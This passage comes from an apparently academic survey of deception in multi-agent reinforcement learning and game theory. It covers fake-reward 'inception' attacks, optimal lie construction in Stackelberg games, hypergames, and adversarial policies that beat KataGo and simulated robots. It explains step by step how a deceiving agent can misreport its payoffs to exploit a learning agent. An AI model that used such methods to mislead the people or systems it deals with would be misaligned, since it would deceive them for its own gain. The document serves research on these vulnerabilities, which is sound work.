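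McMahan and colleagues call their own problem complex in general but do not prove that it is NP-hard. Instead, they restrict the kind of lie.

### From fake rewards to feigned policies

The restriction is to consider only fakes under which one deceiver policy is strictly dominant. The definition comes from Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Applied to the deceiver, a policy π₂† is strictly dominant with margin ι > 0 if, at every step h and in every state s,

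Q_h(s, a₁, π₂†(s)) ≥ Q_h(s, a₁, a₂) + ι

for every victim action a₁ and every alternative a₂. Q_h is the reported reward for the current step plus the reported rewards that the deceiver can expect if it follows π₂† afterwards. The margin can be as small as one likes.

To form a belief from such a report, the victim only has to assume that a rational player never plays a strictly dominated action. At the last step, this rules out every action except the dominant one. The same argument then applies to each earlier step in turn, so the belief set shrinks to the single policy π₂†. Nash equilibrium and maximin lead to the same conclusion, so the deceiver does not need to know which of these the victim uses.

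Once the victim is certain of π₂†, the rest of the fake reward function has no further influence on its play. Two fakes that make the same policy dominant are therefore worth the same to the deceiver, and the choice of a reward function becomes the choice of a policy. McMahan and colleagues state this as a lemma:

max_{R₂† ∈ 𝒟} V₂*(R₂†) = max_{π₂† ∈ Π₂ᴰ} V₂*(π₂†).

𝒟 is the set of reward functions with a strictly dominant policy, and Π₂ᴰ is the set of deterministic deceiver policies. Randomised policies are unnecessary because each one earns an average of what the deterministic policies it mixes earn, so it cannot earn more than the best of them.

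The lemma also needs the reverse direction, that some reward function makes any given deterministic policy dominant. McMahan and colleagues give a formula for one:

R₂,h†(s, a) = ι · (H − h + 1)(H − h + 2)/2 if a₂ = π₂†(s) at step h, and 0 otherwise.

In a game with two steps, the deceiver claims a bonus of 3ι for the feigned action at the first step and ι at the second. A bonus of ι at both steps would be enough. The bonus is available in every state, so a player with these rewards could never increase its future reward by departing from the policy now.

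Such a reward function is odd to announce because it implies that the deceiver cares only about its own actions and not about prices or anything else the victim does. If the lie has to resemble the truth, McMahan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from reward poisoning. Wu and colleagues study an outsider who edits the recorded rewards that several agents learn from. Their linear program finds the smallest total change that makes a chosen policy dominant. In the shop, the rug's reward has to exceed the lamp's by some ε in both rows, so the rewards must change by at least 5 + ε in one row and 1 + ε in the other. The rug rumour in the previous section changes them by exactly these minimum amounts.

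A victim gains little by knowing the range of possible rewards. If all rewards lie between −b and b, the deceiver can report b for the feigned action and −b for every other action, which makes the feigned policy dominant with any margin up to 2b.

### Choosing the policy state by state

The deceiver now has a finite list to search, but the list is long. With two actions, ten states and ten steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. McMahan and colleagues avoid going through them by working backwards from the last step. In each state, their Algorithm 3 does the following:

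1. It builds payoff tables Q̂₁ for the victim and Q̂₂ for the deceiver, as in the previous section.
2. It tries each deceiver action j as the feigned one. A victim certain of j picks a row with the highest entry in column j of Q̂₁. That entry is what the victim expects to earn.
3. It computes what the deceiver can really secure against those rows, max_y min_{x ∈ BR(j)} xᵀQ̂₂y, where BR(j) is the set of the victim's best responses to j.
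4. It keeps the j with the highest result, and stores what each player expects for use one step earlier.

If the victim has only one best response, the third step picks the largest entry in that response's row of Q̂₂. If several rows tie, it uses the linear programs from the previous section. The procedure makes one trial for each combination of action, state and time step, or 200 trials in the example with 10³⁰ policies.

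According to Theorem 3 in the paper, this method takes polynomial time to find a feigned policy that attains the best value in the lemma above. The time bound is right, but the claim that the policy is always the best needs a condition that McMahan and colleagues leave out.

### An example with two days

Suppose that the shopkeeper has to decide today whether to pack up for tomorrow's market or to stay and serve customers. If it packs, it sells nothing today. If it serves, it misses the market and the game ends. The buyer, who is again the deceiver, can buy candles today or skip them. At the market, the players face a version of the lamp-and-rug game in which a full-price lamp is worth more to both of them than before:

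| Market | L: buyer goes for the lamp | R: buyer goes for the rug |
|---|---|---|
| U: shopkeeper firm on the rug | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D: shopkeeper firm on the lamp | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The algorithm first compares feigning L with feigning R. If the buyer feigns L, the shopkeeper plays D, expecting a payoff of 3, and the buyer can get at most 2. If the buyer feigns R, the shopkeeper plays U, expecting 1, and the buyer gets 5 by taking the discounted lamp. The algorithm keeps R and stores the two payoffs as the pair (1, 5).

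It then turns to today. Serving earns the shopkeeper 2 and the buyer 1 if the buyer wants candles, and nothing for either otherwise. Packing earns nothing today but leads to the market, so the stored pair goes into that row:

| Today | Buyer buys candles | Buyer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper packs | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Shopkeeper serves | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer pretends to want candles, the shopkeeper stays to serve and the buyer gets a reward of 1. If it pretends not to want them, the shopkeeper packs, and the buyer gets 5 at the market. The algorithm therefore has the buyer claim that it doesn't want candles today but wants a rug tomorrow. With the formula above, the fake reward function gives 3ι for skipping the candles and ι for going for the rug.

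The buyer needs the candle lie because of the rug lie. A shopkeeper who believes the rug lie expects only 1 from the market, so it would stay at home if it also hoped to sell candles. If the buyer were honest, the shopkeeper would expect 3 at the market and go there, and the payoffs would be 3 for the shopkeeper and 2 for the buyer. With both lies, the shopkeeper gets 0 and the buyer gets 5.

### When working backwards fails

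Suppose we change one entry. Passers-by will now take the candles if the buyer doesn't, so serving earns the shopkeeper 2 either way. The market table is the same, so the algorithm again keeps R and stores (1, 5). But today the shopkeeper prefers 2 from serving to 1 from packing, whatever the buyer says about candles, so it stays at home and the buyer gets 1.

An honest buyer would still get 2, because the shopkeeper would expect 3 from the market. In this game, the algorithm returns a lie that gives the deceiver less reward than telling the truth would.

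The algorithm goes wrong at the market, where it compares the two feigned actions only by what the buyer earns once the shopkeeper is there. A feigned action also changes what the shopkeeper expects to earn at the market, and so whether it goes there at all. McMahan and colleagues prove the theorem by analogy with their result for a fixed report, where what the victim expects to earn from each later state is also fixed. But when the deceiver is still choosing the report, those expectations depend on its choice.

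The algorithm is exact if the victim's actions do not affect the next state. The later reward the victim expects is then the same for all its actions, so it cannot change the victim's choice. This condition holds in all one-step games and in the shop with a single lamp, where only the buyer's choice determines whether the lamp is still there on the second day. In other games, the deceiver would have to store every pair that some combination of later feigned actions can produce, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

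A similar difficulty arises in Stackelberg games, because the follower responds to the leader's whole policy. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre et al., 2025) proves that re-optimising the leader's choice at a single step can spoil the solution, even when the values used for later steps are correct. In its example, two players take turns to stop or continue while the stakes rise. Step-by-step reasoning can lead to an immediate stop with payoffs of 1 and 0, although the players could have reached 2 and 4.

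They also prove that finding the leader's best deterministic policy is NP-hard if the policy may depend only on the current state. A feigned policy also depends only on the current state, and the victim responds to it as a follower would. The proof doesn't directly apply to deception, because a leader has to carry out its policy and a deceiver does not, but it makes a fast, exact version of Algorithm 3 seem unlikely. Dibangoye and colleagues solve their own problem by tracking every situation that the follower's possible responses could lead to and discarding only those that cannot matter later.

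### Lies without a dominant action

Even in a single step, the restriction to dominant actions can hide the best lie. Suppose that a shopkeeper can stock only lamps (U), only rugs (D) or some of each (M). It earns 3 if it has specialised in what the buyer wants, nothing if it has specialised in the other item, and 2 from a mixed stock. The buyer slightly prefers lamps, but above all it wants a shop with a mixed stock:

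| | L: buyer wants a lamp | R: buyer wants a rug |
|---|---|---|
| U: only lamps | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D: only rugs | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| M: some of each | 2, 5 | 2, 4 |

If the buyer makes L look dominant, as it truly is, the shopkeeper stocks only lamps and the buyer earns 1. If the buyer makes R look dominant, the shopkeeper stocks only rugs and the buyer earns at most 1. Making an action look dominant never leads the shopkeeper to choose M, because a shopkeeper who is certain of the buyer's choice always does better by specialising.

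The buyer should claim that it doesn't mind which item it gets. The shopkeeper then believes the buyer might play any mix of L and R. Stocking only lamps or only rugs could earn the shopkeeper nothing, and tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees 1.5 on average. M guarantees 2, so the shopkeeper plays M, and the buyer asks for a lamp and earns 5.

This lie leaves the buyer's actual choice in the belief set, whereas the rug rumour persuaded the shopkeeper to rule out what the buyer was really going to do. The shopkeeper earns exactly the 2 that it calculated, but it would have earned 3 if it had known the truth. A victim can therefore lose by being too uncertain as well as by being too sure, so a deceiver may want to encourage its caution.

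McMahan and colleagues mention this possibility in a remark on "dominant mixtures". Their algorithm can try sets of actions as well as single actions, and the fake reward function then makes every action in the set equally good and better than the rest. This requires the further assumption that the victim treats all mixtures of the tied actions as possible. It also takes more time, since ten actions have 1,023 non-empty subsets and twenty have more than a million. The method remains fast only if the deceiver limits itself to small sets or to a short list of sets.

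A false reward can also work without giving the buyer a dominant action, even a tied one. The buyer could claim to prefer rugs in a shop full of lamps, lamps in a shop full of rugs, and to have no preference in a mixed shop. In every Nash equilibrium of the reported game, the shopkeeper plays M, and the buyer chooses the lamp with a probability between ⅓ and ⅔. A shopkeeper who reasons by Nash equilibrium would therefore stock some of each. But a shopkeeper who only assumes that buyers avoid dominated actions would learn nothing from this report, so the deceiver has to know more about how its victim reasons than it would if the false reward gave the buyer a dominant action.

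No known method efficiently searches all such false rewards. The best one with a dominant action gives only a lower bound on what a deceiver could gain. In the stocking example, the bound is 1, but the buyer can get 5, so the bound is not a reliable estimate of how much damage lies could do in a given game.

### What the deceiver has to know

McMahan and colleagues' paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The attack also assumes that the deceiver knows the victim's rewards and beliefs and the transition probabilities, and a small error can greatly reduce the deceiver's reward. In the two-day example, a buyer who overlooks the passers-by tells both lies expecting to earn 5, but earns only 1. It would have earned 2 by being honest.

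The attack's running time is also polynomial only in the number of states, which can be very large. If the state records which of twenty items are still on the shelf, there are more than a million states. Large problems in reinforcement learning usually require approximate policies, and McMahan and colleagues do not examine how well their attack works against a victim that has learned such a policy.

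The model has only two players. With more, a feigned action has to beat its alternatives against every combination of the others' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Wu and colleagues show that, for some datasets, the total change needed to make a policy dominant grows just as fast. This is a problem for a deceiver whose false reward function must stay close to the true one, but not for one that can announce any reward function.

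In the closest later work, Gould and Vamvoudakis also compute the best false payoff table for their zero-sum games. Their exact formulation multiplies two unknowns, the change to the table and the victim's strategy, so it is not a linear program. Solving it requires splitting the problem into more and more cases, which takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

The faster method also restricts the kind of lie. It finds the highest guaranteed payoff that any permitted lie could make the victim expect, then considers only lies that create this expectation. Any strategy that reaches the expected payoff must be optimal for the victim, so the victim's maximisation problem reduces to a few linear constraints. A binary search with linear programs then solves the remaining problem. In 100 random games with five actions per player, both methods improved the deceiver's payoff,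 and the improvement grew as the limit Δ on the size of the lie rose. The exact method always gained more on average, but its running time rose steeply with the size of the game.

These simulations support the general approach of searching a convenient family of lies, but they do not test inception attacks. The simulated victims also followed the assumed decision rule exactly. Gould and Vamvoudakis leave to future work games in which players interact repeatedly and can revise their beliefs.

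## Which assumption creates the weakness?

McMahan and colleagues conclude that "standard rationality notions produce vulnerabilities when misinformation is present". The shopkeeper's mistake depends on three textbook assumptions: the buyer is rational, the shopkeeper knows the buyer's reward function, and both facts are common knowledge. A victim can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the others, and doing so changes which lies work on it.

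### Giving up one premise at a time

Suppose the shopkeeper believes the rug rumour but doesn't assume that buyers act on their preferences. A buyer who prefers the rug might then choose the lamp, so the belief set contains every strategy and the shopkeeper tosses its coin. Lies about rewards can't change that, but the buyer can lie about actions by forging a record of past rug purchases. If the shopkeeper expects the pattern to continue, it will be firm on the rug as before. Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't help either, since small doubts don't change the shopkeeper's choice.

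Now suppose the shopkeeper assumes that the buyer is rational but ignores what it hears about the buyer's tastes. Every action is best under some reward function, so assuming rationality doesn't rule out any action, and the shopkeeper tosses its coin again. Lying about rewards no longer helps the buyer, who still earns 3, compared with 1 if the shopkeeper knew the truth. In the stocking example from the previous section, a shopkeeper who ignores all reports stocks some of each, so the buyer gets its 5 without lying.

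The rug rumour does not need common knowledge. The shopkeeper only has to believe that the buyer prefers rugs and acts on its preferences. The buyer's beliefs about the shopkeeper don't matter because, according to the rumour, the rug is better for the buyer whatever the shopkeeper does.

Other lies depend on more layers of belief. Suppose the shopkeeper can also close early, which lowers its reward by 1 whatever the buyer does. The buyer claims to prefer the rug if the shop is open and the lamp if it is closed. The shopkeeper can rule out the lamp only if it believes that the buyer expects a rational shopkeeper to stay open. Without that belief, it tosses its coin and the lie fails.

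For the rug rumour, the results are as follows. "Honest" means that the buyer reports its tastes truthfully, whether it prefers lamps or rugs.

| What the shopkeeper assumes | Payoff from an honest buyer | Payoff from a lying lamp-lover |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is rational, the report is true, and both are common knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| The same, without common knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| The report is true, but the buyer may do anything | ½ | ½ |
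| The buyer is rational, but the report may be worthless | ½ | ½ |

McMahan and colleagues do assume that the victim's belief set is common knowledge. But the players have common knowledge only that the shopkeeper holds its belief, and the belief itself may be false. The shopkeeper sees no danger in being predictable, which seemed odd earlier, because it is certain that it faces a rug-lover, who would take the rug anyway.

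### Rationality or trust?

There is a good case that the weakness comes from assuming rationality. Without assuming that the buyer is rational, the shopkeeper could not use a report about the buyer's tastes to predict what the buyer will do. The shopkeeper's own rationality matters too, because it lets the deceiver calculate how the shopkeeper will respond to each lie. A shopkeeper who was always firm on the lamp would be unaffected by the rumour and would earn 1 from every lamp-lover.

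However, the shopkeeper is right to assume that the buyer is rational, since the buyer wants the lamp and takes it. The false premise is the report. A shopkeeper who corrects the report and still assumes rationality earns 1, while one who keeps the false report and stops assuming rationality earns only ½. The stubborn shopkeeper does well against buyers who want the lamp only by luck, and earns nothing from those who want the rug.

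The lie therefore depends on the victim's rationality and trust, but only the trust is misplaced. Textbook game theory assumes that players *know* each other's rewards, and nobody can know something false. An inception attack violates this assumption, so it shows that a player can lose a great deal by reasoning correctly from a false report, but not that the textbook assumptions are dangerous when they hold.

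Many multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms learn from their own rewards by trial and error and never represent anyone else's, so McMahan and colleagues go too far when they write that all standard algorithms assume common knowledge of rationality. A learner that doesn't represent other agents' rewards can't be misled about them, though it may have other weaknesses.

### Players with different pictures of the same game

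In 1977, Peter Bennett proposed the *hypergame*, a model in which each player has its own, possibly wrong, picture of who is playing, what they can do and what they want. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a hierarchy of such models. At level 0, all players share the correct picture. At level 1, their pictures differ and nobody realises it. At level 2, at least one player knows that another may see the game differently. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) uses level 2 for deception, because a deceiver has to know about the victim's mistake to reason about it. The inception attack fits level 2 and has precedents in hypergame research. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) cites work on deceivers who misrepresent their preferences and know everything about their targets.

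Trencsenyi and colleagues define a *hypergame Nash equilibrium* as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's picture of the game. The shop game has none, because the only equilibrium is (U, R) in the shopkeeper's picture and (D, L) in the buyer's. The definition therefore covers misunderstandings in which everyone still plays as the others expect, but not a successful lie.

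Misinformation games use a looser definition. Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues (2024) write such a game as a list (G⁰, G¹, …, Gⁿ) in *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, where G⁰ is the actual game and Gⁱ is the game player i thinks it is playing. In a *natural misinformed equilibrium*, each player i plays its part of a Nash equilibrium of Gⁱ, and everyone receives the payoffs of G⁰. In the shop, the shopkeeper plays U because it believes the equilibrium is (U, R), and the buyer plays L because it knows the equilibrium is (D, L). The actual payoffs are 0 and 5, as in the inception model.

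The two models agree here because the lamp is the buyer's best choice whatever the shopkeeper does. They would differ if the buyer mainly wanted a bargain, getting 5 from a discounted lamp, 1 from a discounted rug and nothing from a full-price item. In the only equilibrium of the true game, the buyer then picks each item half the time. If it does so against a shopkeeper who believes the rug rumour and plays U, it earns 2.5 on average. A buyer who knows that the shopkeeper believes the rumour takes the lamp every time and earns 5. The natural misinformed equilibrium doesn't include this adjustment to the shopkeeper's false belief, so it describes players who are mistaken about the game better than it describes a deceiver.

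In both models, unlike in Harsanyi's Bayesian games, the victim doesn't know that it might be wrong. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) traces this to the agent's design. If the designer expects that messages may arrive garbled, the agent can treat every payoff table it receives as uncertain. Otherwise, it acts on whatever table arrives. The false tables in this paper come from random noise, so a victim can make the same mistake without a deceiver.

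Varsos and colleagues also study what happens when players find out their real payoffs. After each round, every player hears what both players earned, corrects the cell of its own table for the actions just played, and plays an equilibrium of the corrected table. This doesn't expose the rug rumour, because the rumour overstates only what the buyer gains from rugs. When the shopkeeper plays U and the buyer takes the lamp, the announced payoffs are 0 and 5, which already match the shopkeeper's table, so the shopkeeper corrects nothing and keeps playing U.

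The result is different if the buyer lies about the lamp, for example by claiming to value it at −1 and the rug at 0. The first sale then corrects one cell of the shopkeeper's table, and the shopkeeper starts to vary its play. Once the shopkeeper has been firm on the lamp and seen the buyer take it anyway, its table shows that the buyer always prefers the lamp, and the shopkeeper plays D from then on. A lie lasts under this procedure if it concerns only outcomes that never occur.

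The procedure misses the rug lie because it corrects payoffs but draws no conclusion from the buyer's choice. The buyer supposedly loves rugs but bought a lamp. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that a choice can look irrational to one player and still be rational given how the other understands the game. A shopkeeper who keeps trusting the report must conclude that the buyer is irrational, and can do no better than toss a coin. If the shopkeeper instead concludes that the report was false, it can play D and earn 1.

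### Losing to an odd opponent

A trained agent can also lose badly to an opponent that has told it nothing false about rewards. These losses have a different cause, although researchers often discuss them alongside deception.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the first well-known demonstration of the weakness, in simulated robotics. The victims had learned by *self-play*, by practising against copies or earlier versions of the agents in training. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, using fewer than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, while the normal one won 47%.

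To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the odd blocker, so that blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. But the blinded runner lost 78% of its games to the normal blocker, because hiding the position also removed information the runner needed.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to capture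 the ring. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. KataGo misjudged the position on the board, typically giving itself a more than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. Both sides were playing to win, as the rules imply, and the adversary did so effectively. A more accurate model of its opponent's rewards would not have helped KataGo.

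### Why an exact equilibrium could not lose this way

Both the robot games and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which an equilibrium policy comes with a guarantee. Let A be the payoff table of the player with the fixed policy, and let (x\*, y\*) be a Nash equilibrium with value v = x\*ᵀAy\*. The opponent wants this number to be as low as possible, and y\* is its best response to x\*. Therefore, for every strategy y that the opponent might use,

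x\*ᵀAy ≥ x\*ᵀAy\* = v.

An opponent cannot lower the player's average payoff by departing from y\*. In Go, a player with an equilibrium policy would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, if the players took turns going first and a draw counted as half a win.

The guarantee holds without any of the three premises. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are also the security strategies, which a player can compute from its own payoffs alone. The shop game is not zero-sum, so its equilibrium doesn't provide this guarantee. The shopkeeper's strategy in the only equilibrium is D, which earns the shopkeeper nothing if the buyer chooses the rug.

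An agent's *exploitability* is the amount by which its payoff against its worst opponent falls short of v. Its payoff against an adversarial policy gives a lower bound on its exploitability. KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move, won under 3% of its games against such a policy, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The weakness therefore comes from training that stopped far from an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real training visits very few of them. An agent that meets only opponents like itself may never see the positions an unusual opponent would create.

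### Attempts at a defence

The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the adversary, which cut the odd blocker's win rate in the robot game from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new blocker won at least as often as the first had, though it had to win differently, by tripping the runner up.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved program along with two other defences:

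| Defence | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Adversary won 56% at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Adversary won 81% at 512 positions per move, with under 5% of the victim's training compute |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | Ring attacks still worked |

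Each retrained program defended well against the attacks it was trained on but not against new variants, many of which human players would find no harder to stop. The vulnerable programs other than the transformer all used convolutional networks, which might have been the cause. The transformer result rules that out, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. More search helps but does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when the program examined sixteen times as many positions.

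Other researchers have tried to widen the range of opponents an agent meets in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, league training and policy-space response oracles, in the fighting game Street Fighter. Both build a population of opponents, and they generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But newly trained opponents and human players still found weaknesses. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that when resources are limited, the opponents added to the population are undertrained.

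Retraining based on game theory has also had some success. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a method called PATROL defended well against its attack in a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary. PATROL's theory does not extend to games with more parties. Cooperative games pose a further problem because an adversary can lower its partner's score just by sabotaging the shared task, which reveals little about the partner's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a training method that prevents this self-sabotage, and the resulting policies coped better with unfamiliar partners.

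## How can a follower fake its payoffs to a leader who is learning them?

The victim of an inception attack believes a report about the deceiver's rewards and never checks it. A more careful agent could ignore such reports, try different strategies, and infer the other player's rewards from its responses. Researchers have studied this kind of learning closely in Stackelberg games, where the leader commits to a strategy before the follower responds. A follower can deceive a leader that learns this way by always responding as if it had different payoffs.

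### Why a leader needs the follower's payoffs

Suppose the shop now sells only lamps. Each day the shopkeeper charges either the full price or a discount price, and the buyer must decide whether to come without knowing which. If the buyer stays away, it takes another shop's offer, which it values at α. The shopkeeper's payoff is listed first.

| | Buyer comes | Buyer goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
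| Full price | 1, 0 | 0, α |
| Discount | 0, 1 | 0, α |

Let α be 0.2. If the players choose at the same time, the buyer goes elsewhere in every Nash equilibrium and the shopkeeper earns nothing, because a shopkeeper who expected a visit would charge the full price.

The shopkeeper does better by committing in advance to charge the full price with probability x. The buyer then expects to earn 1 − x by coming, so it comes if x is at most 1 − α, or 0.8. The shopkeeper earns x on average when the buyer comes, so it chooses x = 0.8 and earns 0.8 on average, while the buyer earns 0.2.

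This outcome is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. Let u^L(y, ℓ) be the leader's expected payoff when it commits to the mixed strategy y and the follower plays action ℓ, and let BR(y) be the set of the follower's best responses to y. A commitment x and a response j form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if

(x, j) ∈ argmax_{y, ℓ ∈ BR(y)} u^L(y, ℓ).

The leader considers every possible commitment, works out the follower's response to each, and picks the one that gives the leader the highest payoff. The word "strong" means that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. At x = 0.8 the buyer is indifferent between the two shops, so the definition assumes it chooses the one the leader prefers. The usual justification is that the leader can break the tie with a tiny concession, such as x = 0.799.

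A shopkeeper who doesn't know α can find it by experiment. It might start by charging the full price half the time (x = ½). If the buyer comes, it raises x to ¾, and if not, it lowers x to ¼. By halving the remaining range each time, it soon gets close to the highest x that the buyer accepts. This method assumes that the buyer responds to each x by making the best choice for that day.

### Acting as another buyer

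The lamp shop's payoffs come from an example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which describes the actions only as rows and columns. The follower in that example can do better by responding as if α were higher. In the shop, this means the buyer pretends to have a better offer elsewhere. If the buyer refuses to come whenever x is above 0.01, the shopkeeper infers that α is 0.99.

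| α that the buyer imitates | Probability of full price | Shopkeeper's payoff | Buyer's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the truth) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Anything | 0 | 1 or 0.2 |

The last row shows the risk of imitating α = 1. A buyer who does so comes only if the lamp is always discounted, which earns the shopkeeper nothing. The shopkeeper also earns nothing if the buyer stays away, so it is indifferent between all values of x. The buyer gets 1 if the shopkeeper chooses x = 0, but for any other x the buyer has to stay away to keep imitating α = 1, and gets only 0.2. Birmpas and colleagues therefore also look for lies that leave the leader with a single best choice, as imitating α = 0.99 does.

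The buyer gives up little by lying in this shop. While the shopkeeper searches for the right x, an honest buyer sometimes gets a lamp on better terms than it would have settled for. The liar turns these bargains down, but with the halving method they are worth less than 0.4 in total. After the search, the liar gains about 0.79 more per day than an honest buyer.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, called this kind of lie *imitative* because the follower keeps behaving according to its fake payoffs even after the leader has finished learning. The buyer who spread the rug rumour revealed its lie by taking the lamp, but an imitative follower does exactly what the leader predicts. The leader therefore has no failed prediction to learn from, and its only mistake is to think that the behaviour reveals what the follower wants.

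Gan and colleagues let the follower choose from a finite list of payoff tables. Finding the best lie is then simple, because the follower can work out how the leader would respond to each table and pick the most profitable one. Birmpas and colleagues allow any payoff table, so the follower has infinitely many lies to choose from.

### Which outcomes can a follower bring about?

Theorem 4.1 in Birmpas and colleagues' paper gives a simple answer. Some fake payoff table makes (x, j) a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if

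u^L(x, j) ≥ M, where M = max_y min_ℓ u^L(y, ℓ).

M is the leader's security value. A follower can therefore bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least M, and no other.

The follower can't push the leader's payoff below M, because if the leader expected less than M from committing to x, it would commit to its security strategy instead.

Every outcome above the floor is possible. Suppose the follower threatens to play whatever hurts the leader most unless the leader commits to exactly x, in which case it will play j. Any other commitment then earns the leader at most M, so x is at least as good as the alternatives.

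This threat may look suspicious, though. Suppose the buyer came to the lamp shop when x was 0.3, but not when it was 0.2 or 0.4. No payoffs could explain this, because the buyer's expected gain from coming changes at a constant rate as x rises, so it can change sign only once. A buyer who comes at 0.3 but not at 0.4 must also come at 0.2. A leader who noticed the pattern could conclude that the follower was pretending.

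The follower can make its threat more natural by playing j against every commitment y for which u^L(y, j) ≤ u^L(x, j), since the leader gains nothing by switching from x to such a y. Against any other commitment, it plays the action other than j that hurts the leader most. In the lamp shop, the follower comes whenever x is 0.3 or less. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this gentler threat can produce all the same outcomes as the crude one.

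With three or more actions, however, even the gentler threat may not match any payoff table. In one of their examples, the leader mixes three actions with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃. The follower plays its first action if y₁ is at least ½. Otherwise, it plays its second action if y₂ is larger than y₃ and its third if y₃ is larger. Along the line y₁ = ½, the first action would have to tie with the third wherever y₃ is larger than y₂. But expected payoffs change at a constant rate along a line, so two actions that tie on part of it tie on all of it. The first and third actions would then also tie where y₂ is larger, although the follower is supposed to prefer the first to the third there.

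Birmpas and colleagues solve this problem by constructing a payoff table directly. In the simplest case, the follower claims that each action ℓ other than j is worth −u^L(y, ℓ), as if it cared only about hurting the leader. It claims that j is worth

−u^L(y, k) + c · (u^L(x, j) − u^L(y, j)),

where k is the other action that is worst for the leader at x, and c is a positive number. With these payoffs, j beats k only if it gives the leader no more than the target outcome would. In harder cases, the follower claims to be spiteful only about a chosen subset of its actions, and makes the rest look worse than k. The proof shows how to choose the subset and c in polynomial time.

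In the lamp shop, the buyer's only other action is going elsewhere. If the target is x = 0.01, the formula with c = 1 gives 0 for going elsewhere and 0.01 − y for coming, where y is the probability of a full price. Adding 0.99 to both payoffs gives 0.99 and 1 − y without changing the buyer's choices. These are the payoffs of a buyer whose other offer is worth 0.99.

### Finding the best lie

The follower can now choose the outcome first and work out the lie afterwards. For each of its actions j, it solves

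maximise u^F(x, j)
subject to u^L(x, j) ≥ M,
with the entries of x non-negative and adding up to 1,

where u^F is its true payoff. This is a linear program. The follower solves one for each of its actions, picks the j with the highest result, and constructs a payoff table that leads to it. The whole calculation takes polynomial time, whereas no fast method is known for finding the best inception attack in general.

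The method also applies to the earlier shop with both lamps and rugs, in the version where going for the lamp is dominant. Suppose the shopkeeper commits to being firm on the rug with probability x. If the buyer goes for the lamp, the shopkeeper earns 1 − x and the buyer earns 1 + 4x. An honest buyer always goes for the lamp, so the shopkeeper chooses x = 0 and each player gets 1. The shopkeeper's security value is ½, so the buyer's best lie raises x to ½, which leaves the shopkeeper with ½ and gives the buyer 3.

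To get this outcome, the buyer pretends to be a bargain hunter who goes for whichever item is more likely to be discounted. The shopkeeper can then do no better than toss a coin to decide which item to discount, and the buyer goes for the lamp. The rug rumour earned the buyer 5, but an imitative lie can't take the leader below its security value, because the leader correctly predicts the follower's response to every commitment.

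If the shopkeeper tosses a coin, the bargain hunter is indifferent between the two items. The buyer can avoid relying on this tie by pretending to like lamps slightly more than rugs. The shopkeeper then has a single best commitment, with x slightly below ½, and the buyer earns slightly less than 3. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can usually do this. For any ε > 0, it can find a lie that produces a unique equilibrium and gives it a payoff within ε of the best possible. Finding the lie takes time polynomial in log(1/ε) and the size of the game.

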